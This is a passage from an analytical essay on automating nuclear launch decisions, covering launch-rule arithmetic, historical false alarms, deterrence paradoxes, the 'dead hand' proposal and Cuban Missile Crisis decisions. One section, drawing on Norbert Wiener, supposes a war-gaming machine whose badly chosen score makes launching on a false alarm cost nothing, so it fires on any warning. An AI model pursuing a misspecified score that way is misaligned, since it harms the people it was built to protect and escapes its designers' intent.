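Two governments with the same machine could respond differently to the same warning. The first has plenty of submarines and regards an accidental war as the worst thing it could do, so it sets *F* at 100 and *W* at 1. Its machine launches only if the probability of an attack is above 99 per cent, which no row of the table reaches. The second has nearly all its weapons in silos and thinks that losing them means losing the country, so it sets the two losses equal. Its machine launches at anything above 50 per cent, and in the worst crisis a warning alone is enough. Both machines calculate correctly, but the ratio between the losses is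 a political and moral choice, like the foreign ministry's −20, and includes a judgement of what retaliation is worth once deterrence has failed. The rule also leaves out whether a reputation for launching quickly would have discouraged an attack.

Waiting a few minutes for more evidence is often better than either launching or giving up the chance to launch. Suppose that radar detects 95 per cent of real attacks and gives a false alarm 1 per cent of the time when there is no attack. If the machine puts the probability of an attack at 9 per cent after the satellite warning, it should lower that to about 0.5 per cent if the radar detects nothing, and raise it to about 91 per cent if the radar confirms the warning. The Soviet Union, which planned to retaliate only after explosions, would have lost almost nothing by waiting. For a government that insists on launching before the first warhead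 lands, those few minutes may be all the time it has.

This calculation assumes that the satellite and the radar fail independently. In 1979, the false attack entered the system after the sensor data had been combined, so anyone looking only at the combined display had no second source. A machine that treated the display as two independent confirmations would have assigned a very high probability to an attack without good reason.

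In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener described a further danger in machines that learn to fight by playing war games. Wiener had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Such a war-gaming machine learns to win according to a score its designers chose. If the score leaves out something they care about, the machine may score a win even though the country it was defending is destroyed. Wiener added that a fast machine may do the damage before anyone notices the mistake.

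The launch rule shows how this could happen. Suppose the designers score the machine by how many of its own missiles the enemy destroys on the ground. Launching on a false alarm then doesn't worsen its score, because missiles that have been launched can't be destroyed on the ground. *F* is therefore zero, which makes the right-hand side of the rule zero, and the machine launches on any warning whose probability is above zero, including Petrov's 0.02 per cent.

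Designers would surely catch a mistake that crude, but they might miss a subtler one in testing. If the score left out most of the deaths abroad, *F* might fall from 100 to 4, and the machine would launch when an attack was 80 per cent likely instead of 99. In every ordinary false alarm, it would behave like a machine with the right score. The difference would appear in the worst crisis, when a warning made an attack 84 per cent likely and the machine with the wrong score launched.

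### Does Petrov prove that humans are needed?

Petrov's case is weaker evidence that a human must stay in the loop than people often suggest. His main reason for doubting the warning was the small number of missiles, and a programmer could easily have written that rule into Oko. A fully rational machine would have used the same evidence, and would also have ignored the silence of radars that could not yet have seen anything. Petrov overruled an early fixed-rule system with a faulty filter, so we can learn little from his success about how a person would compare with a much better machine.

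The alarms of 1960, 1979, 1980, 1983 and 1995 all ended without a launch, but that is weak evidence that people judge warnings well. Even if each had carried a 45 per cent chance of a mistaken launch, the chance of getting through all five would have been about 1 in 20. An alarm that ended in nuclear war might also have left nobody to record it. The sociologist's point that people learn from near misses does little to solve this problem, because officials have tended to blame a cheap part or a careless operator. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose argument the National Security Archive summarises, thinks the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 could have ended much worse if they had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a serious political crisis.

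An officer who knew only the manual might also have believed the panel and confirmed the warning. Petrov was an engineer who knew that the software had flaws. Hart and Goldwater approved of how American operators handled a comparable false alarm in June 1980, writing that "the human part correctly evaluated" the false data and prevented anything irrevocable. Podvig is much more critical. The operators could see from the satellites and radars that there was no attack, and NORAD told them several times that it had detected nothing, yet they worked through their checklists for more than half an hour. The checklists had no entry for a display that had stopped making sense. On 6 June the chip produced the same error while NORAD was trying to reproduce it, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

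This was partly because Strategic Air Command's duty officer had standing orders to alert the crews at any indication of an attack. The command told him only afterwards to compare NORAD's figures with the direct sensor data first. A person who follows an order like the original one uses no more judgement than a simple program would. Starting the engines was a reversible precaution and may have been the right one, but it is hard to count it as evidence for human wisdom.

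### What the machine would have to learn from

The better argument for keeping people involved is that, as Schwartz and Horowitz point out, there is very little real-world data on nuclear war from which to train a machine, though there is plenty on other events. Besides the 147 possible threats, American command posts held 3,703 routine conferences in those 18 months, and none of the 3,850 events was an attack. A machine-learning system trained on all of them could score 100 per cent by answering "no attack" every time.

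Its developers would therefore have to supply simulated attacks, and the system would learn what their designers thought an attack would look like. Shanahan (2025), a retired Air Force general who supports many other military uses of AI, doubts that this can be enough. He writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that no current model or simulation captures the whole of nuclear command in a real crisis. The false alarm of 1979 shows another weakness. The apparent attack was a NORAD simulation, so a system trained on NORAD's simulations would probably have immediately classified it as real. Petrov's reasoning would also have failed, because the apparent attack was large. The alarm could be identified as false because the sensors showed no missiles.

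Faults that nobody has seen before are harder still. Suppose a machine considers only two explanations for a strange display, a real attack or one of the sensor faults its designers know about. It starts with a 1 per cent probability that a warning in an ordinary year is real. A real attack would produce a pattern as odd as that of 3 June 1980 one time in a million, and a known fault one time in a billion. Neither explanation fits the display well, but an attack fits 1,000 times better, so correct updating raises its probability from 1 per cent to about 91 per cent. The machine goes wrong because its list leaves out the true explanation, a faulty chip that writes twos.

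The duty officers had never heard of the chip either, but they could tell that something was broken. According to Hart and Goldwater, they rejected the data within minutes because the sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no sensible order and the command posts were seeing different figures.

Designers can give a machine a version of this ability by adding "some fault we haven't thought of" to its list. If unknown faults turn up once in ten years and produce a display this odd one time in 1,000, the 91 per cent falls to about 0.01. That is a large improvement, but both new numbers are guesses. NORAD estimated that equipment faults sent out false information two or three times a year, but had kept no records of them before June 1980. Better records would help, and so might software of the kind Agahi describes, which looks for unusual patterns in sensor readings that suggest broken equipment.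 Such software might well have caught the twos, but the next fault might not have looked unusual. In 1985 the congressional auditors at GAO found that NORAD had dealt with the known causes of false reports but that false reports were still occurring.

Some of the most useful evidence about a missile warning doesn't come from sensors. Khrushchev's visit to New York was in every newspaper, but no one would have thought to connect the newspapers to a radar in Greenland. This is a weaker objection to relying on machines than it used to be, because an LLM can read the news and look for anything that bears on a warning. People in the chain lost the notice that would have explained the Norwegian rocket launch, but a computer with access to diplomatic messages might have found it immediately.

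Petrov's knowledge of Oko would have been harder to supply to a machine. He knew that his superiors had put the system into service too early, which was a good reason to trust its warnings less. A machine could have used that fact only if someone in the Soviet military had entered a low reliability figure for a system that the military had just declared ready. Petrov told Forden and colleagues that, after the alarm, the investigators would not admit that the hardware had flaws and tried to blame him.

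## Would a rational machine carry out a nuclear threat?

A fully rational machine would probably not retaliate for a nuclear attack if retaliation could no longer achieve anything. Retaliation might sometimes help, by destroying weapons the enemy had kept back or deterring a third country from a similar attack. But if it would only kill millions of people in the country that attacked, a machine that placed any value on their lives would not retaliate. An enemy who knew this beforehand would have no reason to fear retaliation, so the machine's restraint would make an attack more likely.

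Strategists have faced this puzzle since the 1950s, when the view emerged that fighting a full-scale nuclear war would be suicidal and therefore irrational, but seriously threatening to fight one could be entirely rational (Kroon, 1996, *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*). Some people hold a moral version of this view. As Anthony Kenny notes in *The Logic of Deterrence*, they defend having nuclear weapons as a deterrent while agreeing that it would be wrong to use them in any circumstances.

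### Acts and policies

Both halves of the 1950s view could be true, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a government values peace at 0, suffering a nuclear attack without retaliating at −100, and suffering one and retaliating at −110, because retaliation adds to the deaths and fallout. The chance of an attack is 1 per cent if the enemy expects retaliation and 10 per cent if it doesn't.

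- Always retaliate: 0.01 × (−110) = −1.1
- Never retaliate: 0.10 × (−100) = −10

Retaliation is far better as a policy. But if the attack comes anyway, retaliating leaves the government with −110 instead of −100. The policy works by changing what the enemy expects, and it is too late for that once the warheads have landed. A fully rational machine would therefore announce the policy in peacetime but not retaliate after an attack.

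The economist Thomas Schelling explored cases like this in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and *Arms and Influence* (1966). *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (Kavka, 1978) summarises his view that someone who wants to deter others may do better by being irrational, having fewer options or knowing less. For example, a small country might deter a large one from invading because everybody knows the small country would fight back, even if that were suicidal.

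The philosopher Gregory Kavka asked what follows for someone who is both rational and morally good. He imagined a nation that can prevent a terrible attack only by really intending to retaliate, because spies would discover a bluff. The intention would very likely prevent the attack, and the harm threatened is no greater than the harm prevented. But if the attack came anyway, the nation would have conclusive moral reasons not to kill millions of innocent people in return.

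Kavka concluded that it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out, because the intention affects other people's behaviour even if the act never happens. But he thought a rational and good person can't form such an intention, because nobody can sincerely intend to do what they know they will have conclusive reason not to do, however firmly they pledge to do it. He therefore concluded that it could be right for good people to corrupt themselves by setting out to become the sort of person who would retaliate.

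He also mentioned that other theorists had discussed getting round this by handing control to a person known to be eager for revenge or to a machine programmed to retaliate automatically.

A fixed-rule machine would carry out the threat because it doesn't compare outcomes. A fully rational machine would face the same problem as Kavka's good person, but its designers could change its goals far more easily than people can change their characters. If they raised the value it assigns to suffering an attack and retaliating from −110 to −90, retaliation would become its best option after an attack. An enemy who read the code would see that the threat was real. However, the machine would then count killing the other country's civilians as a gain.

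David Gauthier, another philosopher, disagreed, arguing that if forming the intention to retaliate is rational, carrying it out is rational too. He made this argument in *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality* (1984) about a nation that wants above all to avoid any nuclear strike and otherwise wants as few as possible, so that retaliating always goes against its wishes. Dworkin (1985), in *Nuclear Intentions*, took a similar view of morality, arguing that acting on a legitimate threat needs no separate justification. David Lewis (1984), in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*, sided with Kavka, but added that forming the intention might be wrong for other reasons, for instance if it was too risky or there were better ways to dissuade the enemy.

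If Gauthier was right in 1984, a fully rational machine would retaliate after all. This view has some merit, because a government that abandons its policy of retaliation once it is attacked never really had the policy, and an enemy good at predicting its behaviour would have attacked sooner. But it is hard to accept that a threat's success in preventing other attacks could justify killing millions of people when it fails.

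Gauthier later retreated from this view. Parfit (2001) explains the change with a case in which someone has become disposed to ignore all threats, which would normally discourage people from making them. Another person threatens him anyway, and will kill them both if ignored. Gauthier at first accepted that ignoring the threat would be rational. He later held that nobody has to stick to a disposition that has plainly failed to make their life go better, and a deterrent threat has plainly failed once the attack comes. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), he acknowledged sometimes departing significantly from his earlier papers. According to MacIntosh, the 1994 theory was meant to imply that it is rational to keep an assurance but not to carry out a threat.

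MacIntosh thinks a consistent theory could count both making the threat and carrying it out as rational only if it required people to revise their aims first, so that carrying out the threat would serve the new aim. Changing −110 to −90 revises a machine's aims in this way. A government that wants a machine to deter therefore has to give it different goals or take away its power to reconsider, and in both cases people have decided in advance to retaliate.

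### The game of chicken

Besides threatening to avenge a nuclear attack, each side in a crisis over territory may threaten nuclear war in the hope that the other will give way. Game theorists compare this to chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. The table gives one driver's payoffs, and the other driver's are the same.

| | Other driver swerves | Other driver holds firm |
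|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 0 | −1 |
| Hold firm | +1 | −100 |

If one driver is going to hold firm, the other should swerve. That gives two stable outcomes, one for each possible winner, and the payoffs favour neither. Two fully rational machines could therefore analyse the game perfectly without being able to determine which of them should give way.

The game also has a mixed equilibrium, in which both drivers choose at random and neither can gain by changing their own odds. Let *q* be the chance that the other driver holds firm. Holding firm is worth (1 − *q*) × 1 + *q* × (−100), or 1 − 101*q*, and swerving is worth −*q*. The two are equal when *q* is 0.01. Each driver therefore holds firm 1 per cent of the time, and they crash in one game out of 10,000.

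Schelling's best-known move is to throw the steering wheel out of the window while the other driver is watching. The other driver can now only swerve and get −1 or crash and get −100, so he swerves. The first driver gets +1 by giving up an option. The other driver doesn't have to be sure that the wheel is gone, because swerving is better whenever the chance that the first driver won't swerve is above 1 per cent.

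If both drivers in a game of chicken throw out their steering wheels, they are certain to crash. Automation doesn't remove this main weakness of commitment as a strategy. Suppose two governments can each install a machine that will never back down, and that a government without one always gives way to a government with one. Choosing whether to install the machine then has the same payoffs as choosing whether to hold firm or swerve, so the governments are still playing chicken, only at an earlier stage. Each would like to commit first and be seen doing it, but if both switch on their machines during the same night, neither will learn about the other's in time to hold back.

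Schelling had another idea, the "threat that leaves something to chance", for threats that nobody would carry out on purpose. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) retells his example of two mountain climbers tied together. One climber's threat to jump unless the other gives in is hard to believe, because both would die. But that climber can move closer to the edge, where either of them might slip.

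With the payoffs above, each climber loses 3 on average from a step that creates a 3 per cent chance of a fatal fall. A climber should give in if doing so would lose only 1, but not if it would lose 5. Schelling therefore described nuclear crises as a "competition in risk taking", in which the side with more at stake has reason to accept more risk. A fully rational machine could make this kind of threat without changing its goals, since accepting a small risk may be its best choice at the time. An unreliable launch system also creates such a risk, whether or not its owner intends it.

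### The case for an American dead hand

The best-known proposal to automate American retaliation is *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2019). It suggested that the United States might need an AI system that could detect and assess an attack, choose a response from a list the president had already approved, and direct the forces to carry it out. Such a system would do more than Perimeter, which mainly checked whether the leadership was still alive.

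Lowther and McGiffin begin by arguing that there is now less time to respond to an attack. Soviet bombers would have taken hours to reach the United States, but missiles cut that to half an hour or less. They quote a RAND engineer who says that a hypersonic cruise missile might strike six minutes after launch. They also point to stealthy cruise missiles, the Avangard hypersonic glider, which can manoeuvre on its way to the target, and the nuclear-powered Poseidon underwater drone.

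*Whither Skynet?* (O'Brien 2019) replies that most of this is less new than it sounds. Over a long distance the Avangard is slower than an ordinary long-range missile, so it would give the president more warning. The Poseidon can't reach Strategic Command's headquarters in Nebraska. Cruise missiles from submarines could hit Washington with little warning, but they could during the Cold War too. O'Brien seems right about the first two weapons. Cruise missiles are the stronger part of Lowther and McGiffin's case, but they are dangerous mainly because radar may not detect them. A faster computer can't respond to a missile that no sensor has detected.

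The next premise is that an enemy might exploit the shortage of time by destroying American command posts before an order to retaliate could go out. This matters most for missiles in silos, because submarines at sea would survive. To ensure that someone can still give the order, O'Brien suggests mobile command posts, refuelling the president's aircraft in flight, and sealed instructions for submarine captains to open if the government has been destroyed. These measures are all cheaper than a new AI system and carry no risk of faulty code starting a war.

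Lowther and McGiffin considered three other options and saw drawbacks in each. The United States could focus on surviving a first strike, for example by moving land-based missiles by road and rail, but this would mean changing a modernisation plan that was already expected to cost $494 billion over a decade. It could adopt a policy of attacking first when intelligence showed that an attack was imminent. Or it could station fast missiles close to Russia and China, to make them as vulnerable as America and more willing to negotiate. The main drawbacks of the first option, though, are its cost and the prospect of absorbing a first strike, which an automated system could not prevent either.

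The proposal also assumes that AI could recognise an attack reliably. Lowther and McGiffin were cautious about this, writing that AI was "no panacea" and that a program can learn the board game Go by playing it repeatedly, which is impossible with nuclear war. O'Brien adds that everyone can see the stones in Go, whereas in a war the enemy would be feeding false data to American sensors and destroying the satellites and communication lines the system relied on. He does want AI to help analysts. In 1962, American intelligence photographed a Soviet cargo ship loading at a nuclear warhead store and later unloading in Cuba, but nobody connected the photographs until January 1963.

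Five years after their first article, Lowther and McGiffin gave more detail in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*. Several algorithms of different designs would have to agree before the system passed on an assessment, and a person would step in if they disagreed. If each of three algorithms mistook one false alarm in 1,000 for an attack, and their errors were independent, all three would be wrong together once in a billion false alarms. But if they all read the same corrupted display, as in the false alarm of 1979, they might well all be wrong together. Calling in a person to settle disagreements is sensible, but it uses up the minutes the system was meant to save.

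Soon after the election, advisers would take the president through a range of possible attacks, and the president would choose a response to each. During an attack, the system in manual mode would only remind the president of the choice that fitted best. In automatic mode, it would match the attack to the nearest scenario and launch the response chosen for it. The president could switch to automatic mode in a crisis and tell the enemy so.

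Lowther and McGiffin point out that presidents don't take part in nuclear exercises, and would be learning on the job in the worst possible circumstances. This is a good argument for the peacetime sessions and perhaps for manual mode, but a weaker one for automatic mode. They say their design avoids giving AI the authority to decide, but in automatic mode the system would classify the attack and fire without further approval, which amounts to making the decision. It could do so even if the attack resembled none of the scenarios, by matching it to the nearest one.

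Automatic mode does, however, answer the puzzle about acts and policies. The president would choose a policy in peacetime, and nobody would reconsider it after an attack. Someone who thinks deterrence requires certainty that the policy will be carried out would find the system useful for that reason.

### When would automation make war less likely?

A simple test can settle whether that certainty is worth having, at least in principle. Let *a* be the yearly chance of an enemy attack without the automated system and *b* the chance with it. Let *f* be the chance that the system launches by mistake in a given year, over and above the chance that people would have done so. Automation lowers the risk of nuclear war only if

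a − b > f

Suppose the system cuts the chance of an attack from 0.5 to 0.3 per cent a year. For that benefit to outweigh the risk of a mistaken launch, it must launch by mistake less than once in 500 years on average. With one serious false alarm a year, it would have to reject more than 499 out of every 500. If false alarms came at the rate American command posts recorded in 1979 and 1980, it would have to launch on fewer than one in about 1,300.

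The benefit cannot exceed *a*. If the chance of an attack is only 0.01 per cent a year, even a system that deterred every attack would have to go 10,000 years between mistaken launches. A country whose submarines already deter its enemies well therefore has little to gain.

Switching the system on only in a crisis makes the test easier to pass. Suppose a crisis carries a 2 per cent chance of an attack and automatic mode halves it. The chance of a mistaken launch then only has to stay below 1 per cent during the crisis. But false alarms may be most frequent in a crisis, which is also when an enemy is most likely to be interfering with the sensors. If the enemy responds with its own automated system, *f* must also include that system's mistakes.

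The test can also favour automation. If a machine rejected false alarms better than officers do, *f* would be negative, and the machine would reduce the risk even if it deterred nobody. The case for automation would then rest on accuracy, but no one has the data to show that such a machine exists.

### Testing automated threats on politicians

Nobody can measure *a* − *b* directly, but Schwartz and Horowitz have tested part of the reasoning behind it. Political scientists disagree about whether nuclear threats are useful for anything except deterring an attack on one's own country. Sceptics point to Pakistan's failure in 1999, when it sent troops into Indian-controlled Kashmir hoping that its nuclear weapons would make India accept the result. Schwartz and Horowitz asked whether such threats work better when a computer would carry them out.

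Their scenario is set in 2030. Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member, and Vladimir Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. In one version, Putin keeps control of the decision. In the other, he announces that AI will launch automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence have confirmed the order, and in the second, the AI system is switched on.

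Schwartz and Horowitz ran the experiment three times. In September 2023 they tested 800 British citizens, about half of whom read each version. They repeated it in February 2024 with about 1,060 people, after removing a sentence in each version about whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision, in case that wording had exaggerated the contrast. In October 2024 they gave the milder versions to 117 members of parliament. Because this group was small, each MP read both versions, in random order.

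The table shows how the answers changed when the threat was automated. The *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if automation had no effect.

| | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance that Russia uses a nuclear weapon if NATO defies it | 12.3 points higher (p < 0.001) | Over 13 points higher | No significant difference, about 39% in both versions |
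| Support for defying the threat | Lower (p < 0.05) | Lower, but not significantly | About 9 points lower (p ≈ 0.02) |
| Perceived chance of accidental nuclear use | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) reports the 13-point figure for 2024, from a sample of over 1,000 citizens. In the 2023 study, 20 per cent of those who read the automated version strongly opposed defying Putin, compared with 10.9 per cent of the others. The researchers had also predicted that automation would make Russia seem more threatening, increase support for military spending and reduce support for nuclear disarmament. None of these effects was significant in 2023, perhaps because any nuclear threat had already shifted opinion so far that automation could add little. The researchers didn't ask the MPs about these outcomes.

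The 95 per cent ranges here are rough estimates calculated from the *p*-values. The range for the 12.3-point effect is no wider than about 5 to 20 points. The range is about 4 to 14 points for the gap in strong opposition and about 1 to 17 points for the effect on MPs, so the effect on MPs could be large or close to zero.

The MPs' answers also don't fit the theory well. Automation was supposed to make people back down by making the threat more believable, but the MPs became less willing to defy Russia without thinking a nuclear strike any more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when they couldn't bargain with the other side's decision-maker, or may have thought voters would forgive them more easily for backing down from a computer. Both explanations are plausible, but they differ from the steering-wheel argument. The strongest evidence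 for that argument comes from members of the public, who would not be making the decision.

A leader can also get much of the effect without a machine. The members of the public surveyed in 2023 first read a vaguer warning that didn't mention nuclear weapons. *Out of the Loop* reports that 35 per cent thought nuclear use likely after the vague warning and 56 per cent after an explicit threat, averaged over the two versions of the threat. Support for defying Russia fell from 54 to 45 per cent. Even against the automated threat, about four in ten still favoured using missiles or aircraft. In the game of chicken, someone who thinks the other driver has an even chance of holding firm should swerve if a crash is at least twice as bad as giving way. Those who wanted to defy Putin presumably thought he was bluffing or that abandoning an ally would be nearly as bad as a nuclear strike.

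These results lend only limited support to Lowther and McGiffin, who want to deter a nuclear attack on the United States. Most enemies probably already believe that the United States would retaliate against such an attack, so automation would add little credibility. It would add more to a threat that is otherwise hard to believe, such as Putin's threat to start a nuclear war over Estonia. The states that would gain most from an automated launch system may therefore be those that want to use nuclear weapons for blackmail.

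### The temptation to bluff

The people in the experiments were told in the scenario that the system was on. A real government would have only the other side's word and whatever its spies could find out. A state that falsely claims to have an automated launch system can frighten its enemies without risking a mistaken launch, so it has a reason to make the claim even if it has no such system. Schwartz and Horowitz think checking would be extremely hard. No state would hand over the source code, because an enemy might find a weakness in it, and leaders are known to dislike giving up control.

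Even so, a claim to have such a machine can work when the other side doubts it. In the game of chicken, the other side should give way if it thinks there is more than a 1 per cent chance that the machine is real. Suppose that one state in 200 has such a machine and always says so, and that one in ten of the others falsely claims to have one and would back down if defied. About 5 per cent of the claims are then true, so it is safer to give way to any of them. If every state makes the claim, only 0.5 per cent are true, and it is better to defy them.

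Bluffing therefore works best while few states do it. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that people would still be more likely to believe such a claim from a government that was losing a war, or from a dictator who didn't trust his own army. Announcing the system publicly would make the claim more believable because the leader would have a reputation to lose, and a visible test might also help.

A state that really had such a machine would suffer from other states' bluffs, because it would need its enemies to believe in the machine before a crisis reached its peak. Lowther and McGiffin suggest that a president who switched to automatic mode could encourage restraint by telling the enemy. If enough governments had already made the same claim falsely, the enemy might reasonably ignore the announcement, and the machine would launch anyway.

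## Do human leaders decide better because they are not purely rational?

Human leaders have sometimes acted more wisely in a crisis than their military doctrine recommended, but this is weak evidence that people decide better by being irrational. The usual example is the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, when President Kennedy dropped an early plan to bomb Soviet missiles in Cuba. A fully rational machine might well have advised the same restraint at several points, and angry or frightened people caused some of the most dangerous moments.

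### What Washington knew on 16 October

On 14 October an American U-2 spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites under construction in Cuba, and Kennedy saw the evidence two days later. This type of missile could reach Washington. According to the State Department's *Memorandum for the record, October 16* (1962), it was hard to tell whether any could be fired yet, because they needed stable, hard platforms and the photographs couldn't confirm that there were any. Nobody had found nuclear warheads either.

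Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* recounts that almost all of Kennedy's advisers at first favoured air strikes. In *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962*, Naftali and Zelikow write that the morning meeting ended with the Pentagon agreeing to study a quick strike, possibly followed by an invasion, while the State Department worked out how to act without losing the support of allies. Kennedy said they were certainly going to take out the missiles, according to the JFK Library's transcript. That afternoon the Joint Chiefs of Staff went further, agreeing with Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, that an attack should hit all significant military targets in Cuba, according to a note to the library's transcript of the evening meeting.

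A fully rational machine with the same information could have chosen either a naval blockade or air strikes. Suppose it scores removing the missiles without a nuclear war at 0, leaving them in Cuba at −10 and a nuclear war at −1,000. It estimates that a blockade has a 2 per cent chance of ending in nuclear war, a 50 per cent chance of leaving the missiles in place and a 48 per cent chance of removing them. Air strikes remove the missiles unless they lead to nuclear war.

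- Blockade: 0.02 × (−1,000) + 0.50 × (−10) = −25
- Air strikes with a 1 per cent chance of nuclear war: 0.01 × (−1,000) = −10
- Air strikes with a 10 per cent chance of nuclear war: 0.10 × (−1,000) = −100

The machine recommends bombing if its estimate of the risk of nuclear war from air strikes is below 2.5 per cent. General Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force, told Kennedy on 19 October that he expected no Soviet military response, so he would presumably have chosen a lower figure.

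The real risk was higher than anyone in Washington knew. The National Security Archive's *Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022) explains that Soviet nuclear warheads were in Cuba from 4 October to 1 December, and American intelligence never detected them. They included warheads for roughly 100 tactical weapons, which are short-range arms for use on or near a battlefield. An American invasion force might have faced these weapons on the beaches. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) also thought there were about 10,000 Soviet troops on the island, when there were more than 40,000.

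A machine could have interpreted the failure to find warheads in Cuba better than some of the advisers did. Suppose it started with a 50 per cent chance that warheads were there, and expected reconnaissance to find them only one time in ten if they were. When reconnaissance found none, the machine should have lowered its estimate only to about 47 per cent. But correct updating would not have revealed how many tactical weapons there were, or whether a Soviet officer would fire them without orders.

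A machine would also have needed the right options. The blockade hardly came up in the first meeting, and McNamara raised it that evening. Kennedy had nearly a week to consider it because Moscow didn't know that he had found the missiles in Cuba. He said in a television interview that December that he would probably have chosen less prudently if he had been forced to act within the first 24 hours. A machine that had to choose immediately from the options raised that first morning could have calculated perfectly and still recommended an attack.

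By 21 October, the military case for air strikes looked weaker. General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Kennedy that the best he could offer was to destroy 90 per cent of the known missiles. If there were 20 missiles and each had a separate 90 per cent chance of being destroyed, the chance of destroying all 20 would be only 12 per cent. This is a purely rational argument for restraint that doesn't depend on mercy or intuition.

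### Reading Khrushchev

The CIA had misjudged the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, before the crisis began. An intelligence estimate of 19 September, included in *Cuban Missile Crisis CIA Documents* (McAuliffe, 1992), concluded that putting missiles in Cuba would depart from Soviet practice. The agency's director, McCone, disagreed. In *Memorandum for Discussion* (McCone, 1962), he reminded his colleagues on 17 October that he had predicted the missiles in at least a dozen reports since August. He had reasoned that the Soviet Union would hardly install so many anti-aircraft missiles in Cuba unless it had something important to protect.

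Sherman Kent, who was responsible for the September estimate, later defended it by arguing that the mistake was Khrushchev's. His argument has some merit, since the deployment was a reckless gamble that failed. But the episode also shows how analysts can go wrong by assuming that an opponent is sensible. A machine that predicted Khrushchev would choose the act with the highest expected value, calculated from Washington's figures for the risks, would have made the same error as Kent.

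Llewellyn Thompson, who had been ambassador in Moscow until that summer and knew Khrushchev personally, did better. In the discussions of 18 October, transcribed in *The Presidential Recordings* (Naftali and Zelikow, 2001), he preferred a blockade to a surprise attack that would kill Russians. He doubted that Soviet ships would resist a blockade, partly because he thought Soviet leaders cared about the legal basis for an action, whatever they did themselves. When Kennedy feared on 27 October that negotiation would not get the missiles out, Thompson told him that it might, provided Khrushchev could claim to have saved Cuba from an invasion. The next day Khrushchev announced that he would withdraw the missiles in return for an American promise not to invade.

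People often call this empathy, meaning seeing a situation as someone else sees it. It doesn't require sympathy, and Thompson wasn't especially soft on the Soviet Union, but he had to understand Khrushchev's pride and political needs. A machine given Thompson's reports from Moscow might have drawn the same conclusion, but one given only the number of missiles on each side could not have.

### The secret trade

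Thompson's advice was only part of what led to the settlement. On the evening of 27 October, Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother, told the Soviet ambassador that American missiles would leave Turkey within four or five months if Moscow kept the arrangement secret. Thompson had opposed such a trade. The historians Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali, who worked with Soviet records, think Khrushchev had decided to give way before he heard of the offer, which would support Thompson's reading. It is hard to be sure how much the offer contributed.

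A fully rational machine would probably have chosen the trade. The missiles in Turkey were obsolete and vulnerable, so giving them up did little military harm. On the scale used above, cutting the chance of nuclear war by one percentage point is worth 10, as much as getting the missiles out of Cuba. The main objection was that Turkey and other allies would feel betrayed, and secrecy reduced that risk. In this case, pride and fear of looking weak counted against a concession that calculation supported.

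A machine might also have had a better memory than Kennedy. At the evening meeting on 16 October, he compared the Soviet move to the United States suddenly putting missiles in Turkey, which he thought would be very dangerous. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, reminded him that the United States had already put missiles there.

The secrecy distorted accounts of the crisis for years. *Thirteen Days* (Kennedy, 1969), the attorney general's memoir, includes a chapter on the importance of putting oneself in the other country's shoes, but it plays down the bargain over Turkey. Theodore Sorensen, who edited the book, admitted this in 1989. Until then, readers could easily conclude that Khrushchev had given in to firmness alone. A machine trained on the histories published by 1980 would have learned the same false lesson about how to end a nuclear crisis.

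### The submarine B-59

Also on 27 October, American warships dropped small practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to surface. The submarine carried a nuclear torpedo and had lost contact with Moscow. A collection published by the National Security Archive (2012) describes extreme temperatures and equipment breakdowns aboard the Soviet submarines near the blockade line. Washington had told Moscow what the practice charges meant, but the submarine captains later said the message never reached them.

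The evidence that Vasily Arkhipov alone refused to fire the nuclear torpedo is less clear than the popular account suggests. In that account, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo, and three officers had to agree before he could fire it. The main source is Vadim Orlov, a signals intelligence officer aboard, whose recollections appear in Mozgovoi's *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (2002). Orlov's description of the decision there doesn't include a lone veto. He remembered Savitsky shouting that they would all die but would sink the Americans, but says that Savitsky then "was able to rein in his wrath" and decided to surface after consulting Arkhipov and the political officer, Ivan Maslennikov.

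Arkhipov described the danger differently in a 1997 talk, translated as *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations* (Arkhipov, 1997). He said that American aircraft flew low over the surfaced submarine, blinded the men on the bridge with searchlights, and then opened fire. A captain could have concluded that war had begun and dived. When Savitsky could see again, he realised that the aircraft were firing past the submarine. Arkhipov did not claim to have stopped a launch. The National Security Archive thinks his talk implicitly confirms that something extraordinary happened that night, and it credits him with helping Savitsky avoid a catastrophic decision. That judgement is probably fair, though nobody can say what Savitsky would have done without him.

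A fully rational machine in command would have used the explosions as evidence of whether war had started. Suppose it initially put the chance of war at 20 per cent. A long series of harmless explosions would be unlikely if the destroyers were trying to sink the submarine, perhaps 5 per cent, but quite likely if they were signalling, perhaps 80 per cent. The chance of war would then fall to about 1.5 per cent, giving the machine good reason not to fire. It also wouldn't suffer from heat or exhaustion. If Arkhipov did stop the submarine from firing, he did it by staying calm while someone else was furious, so his example is poor support for the argument that machines are dangerous because they lack emotion.

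On the same day, Fidel Castro, the Cuban leader, urged Khrushchev to destroy the United States with nuclear weapons if it invaded Cuba, but Khrushchev refused. Goldberg's *What Trump Doesn't Understand About Nuclear War* describes Castro's message as "bellicose and rattled".

### How leaders depart from rational choice

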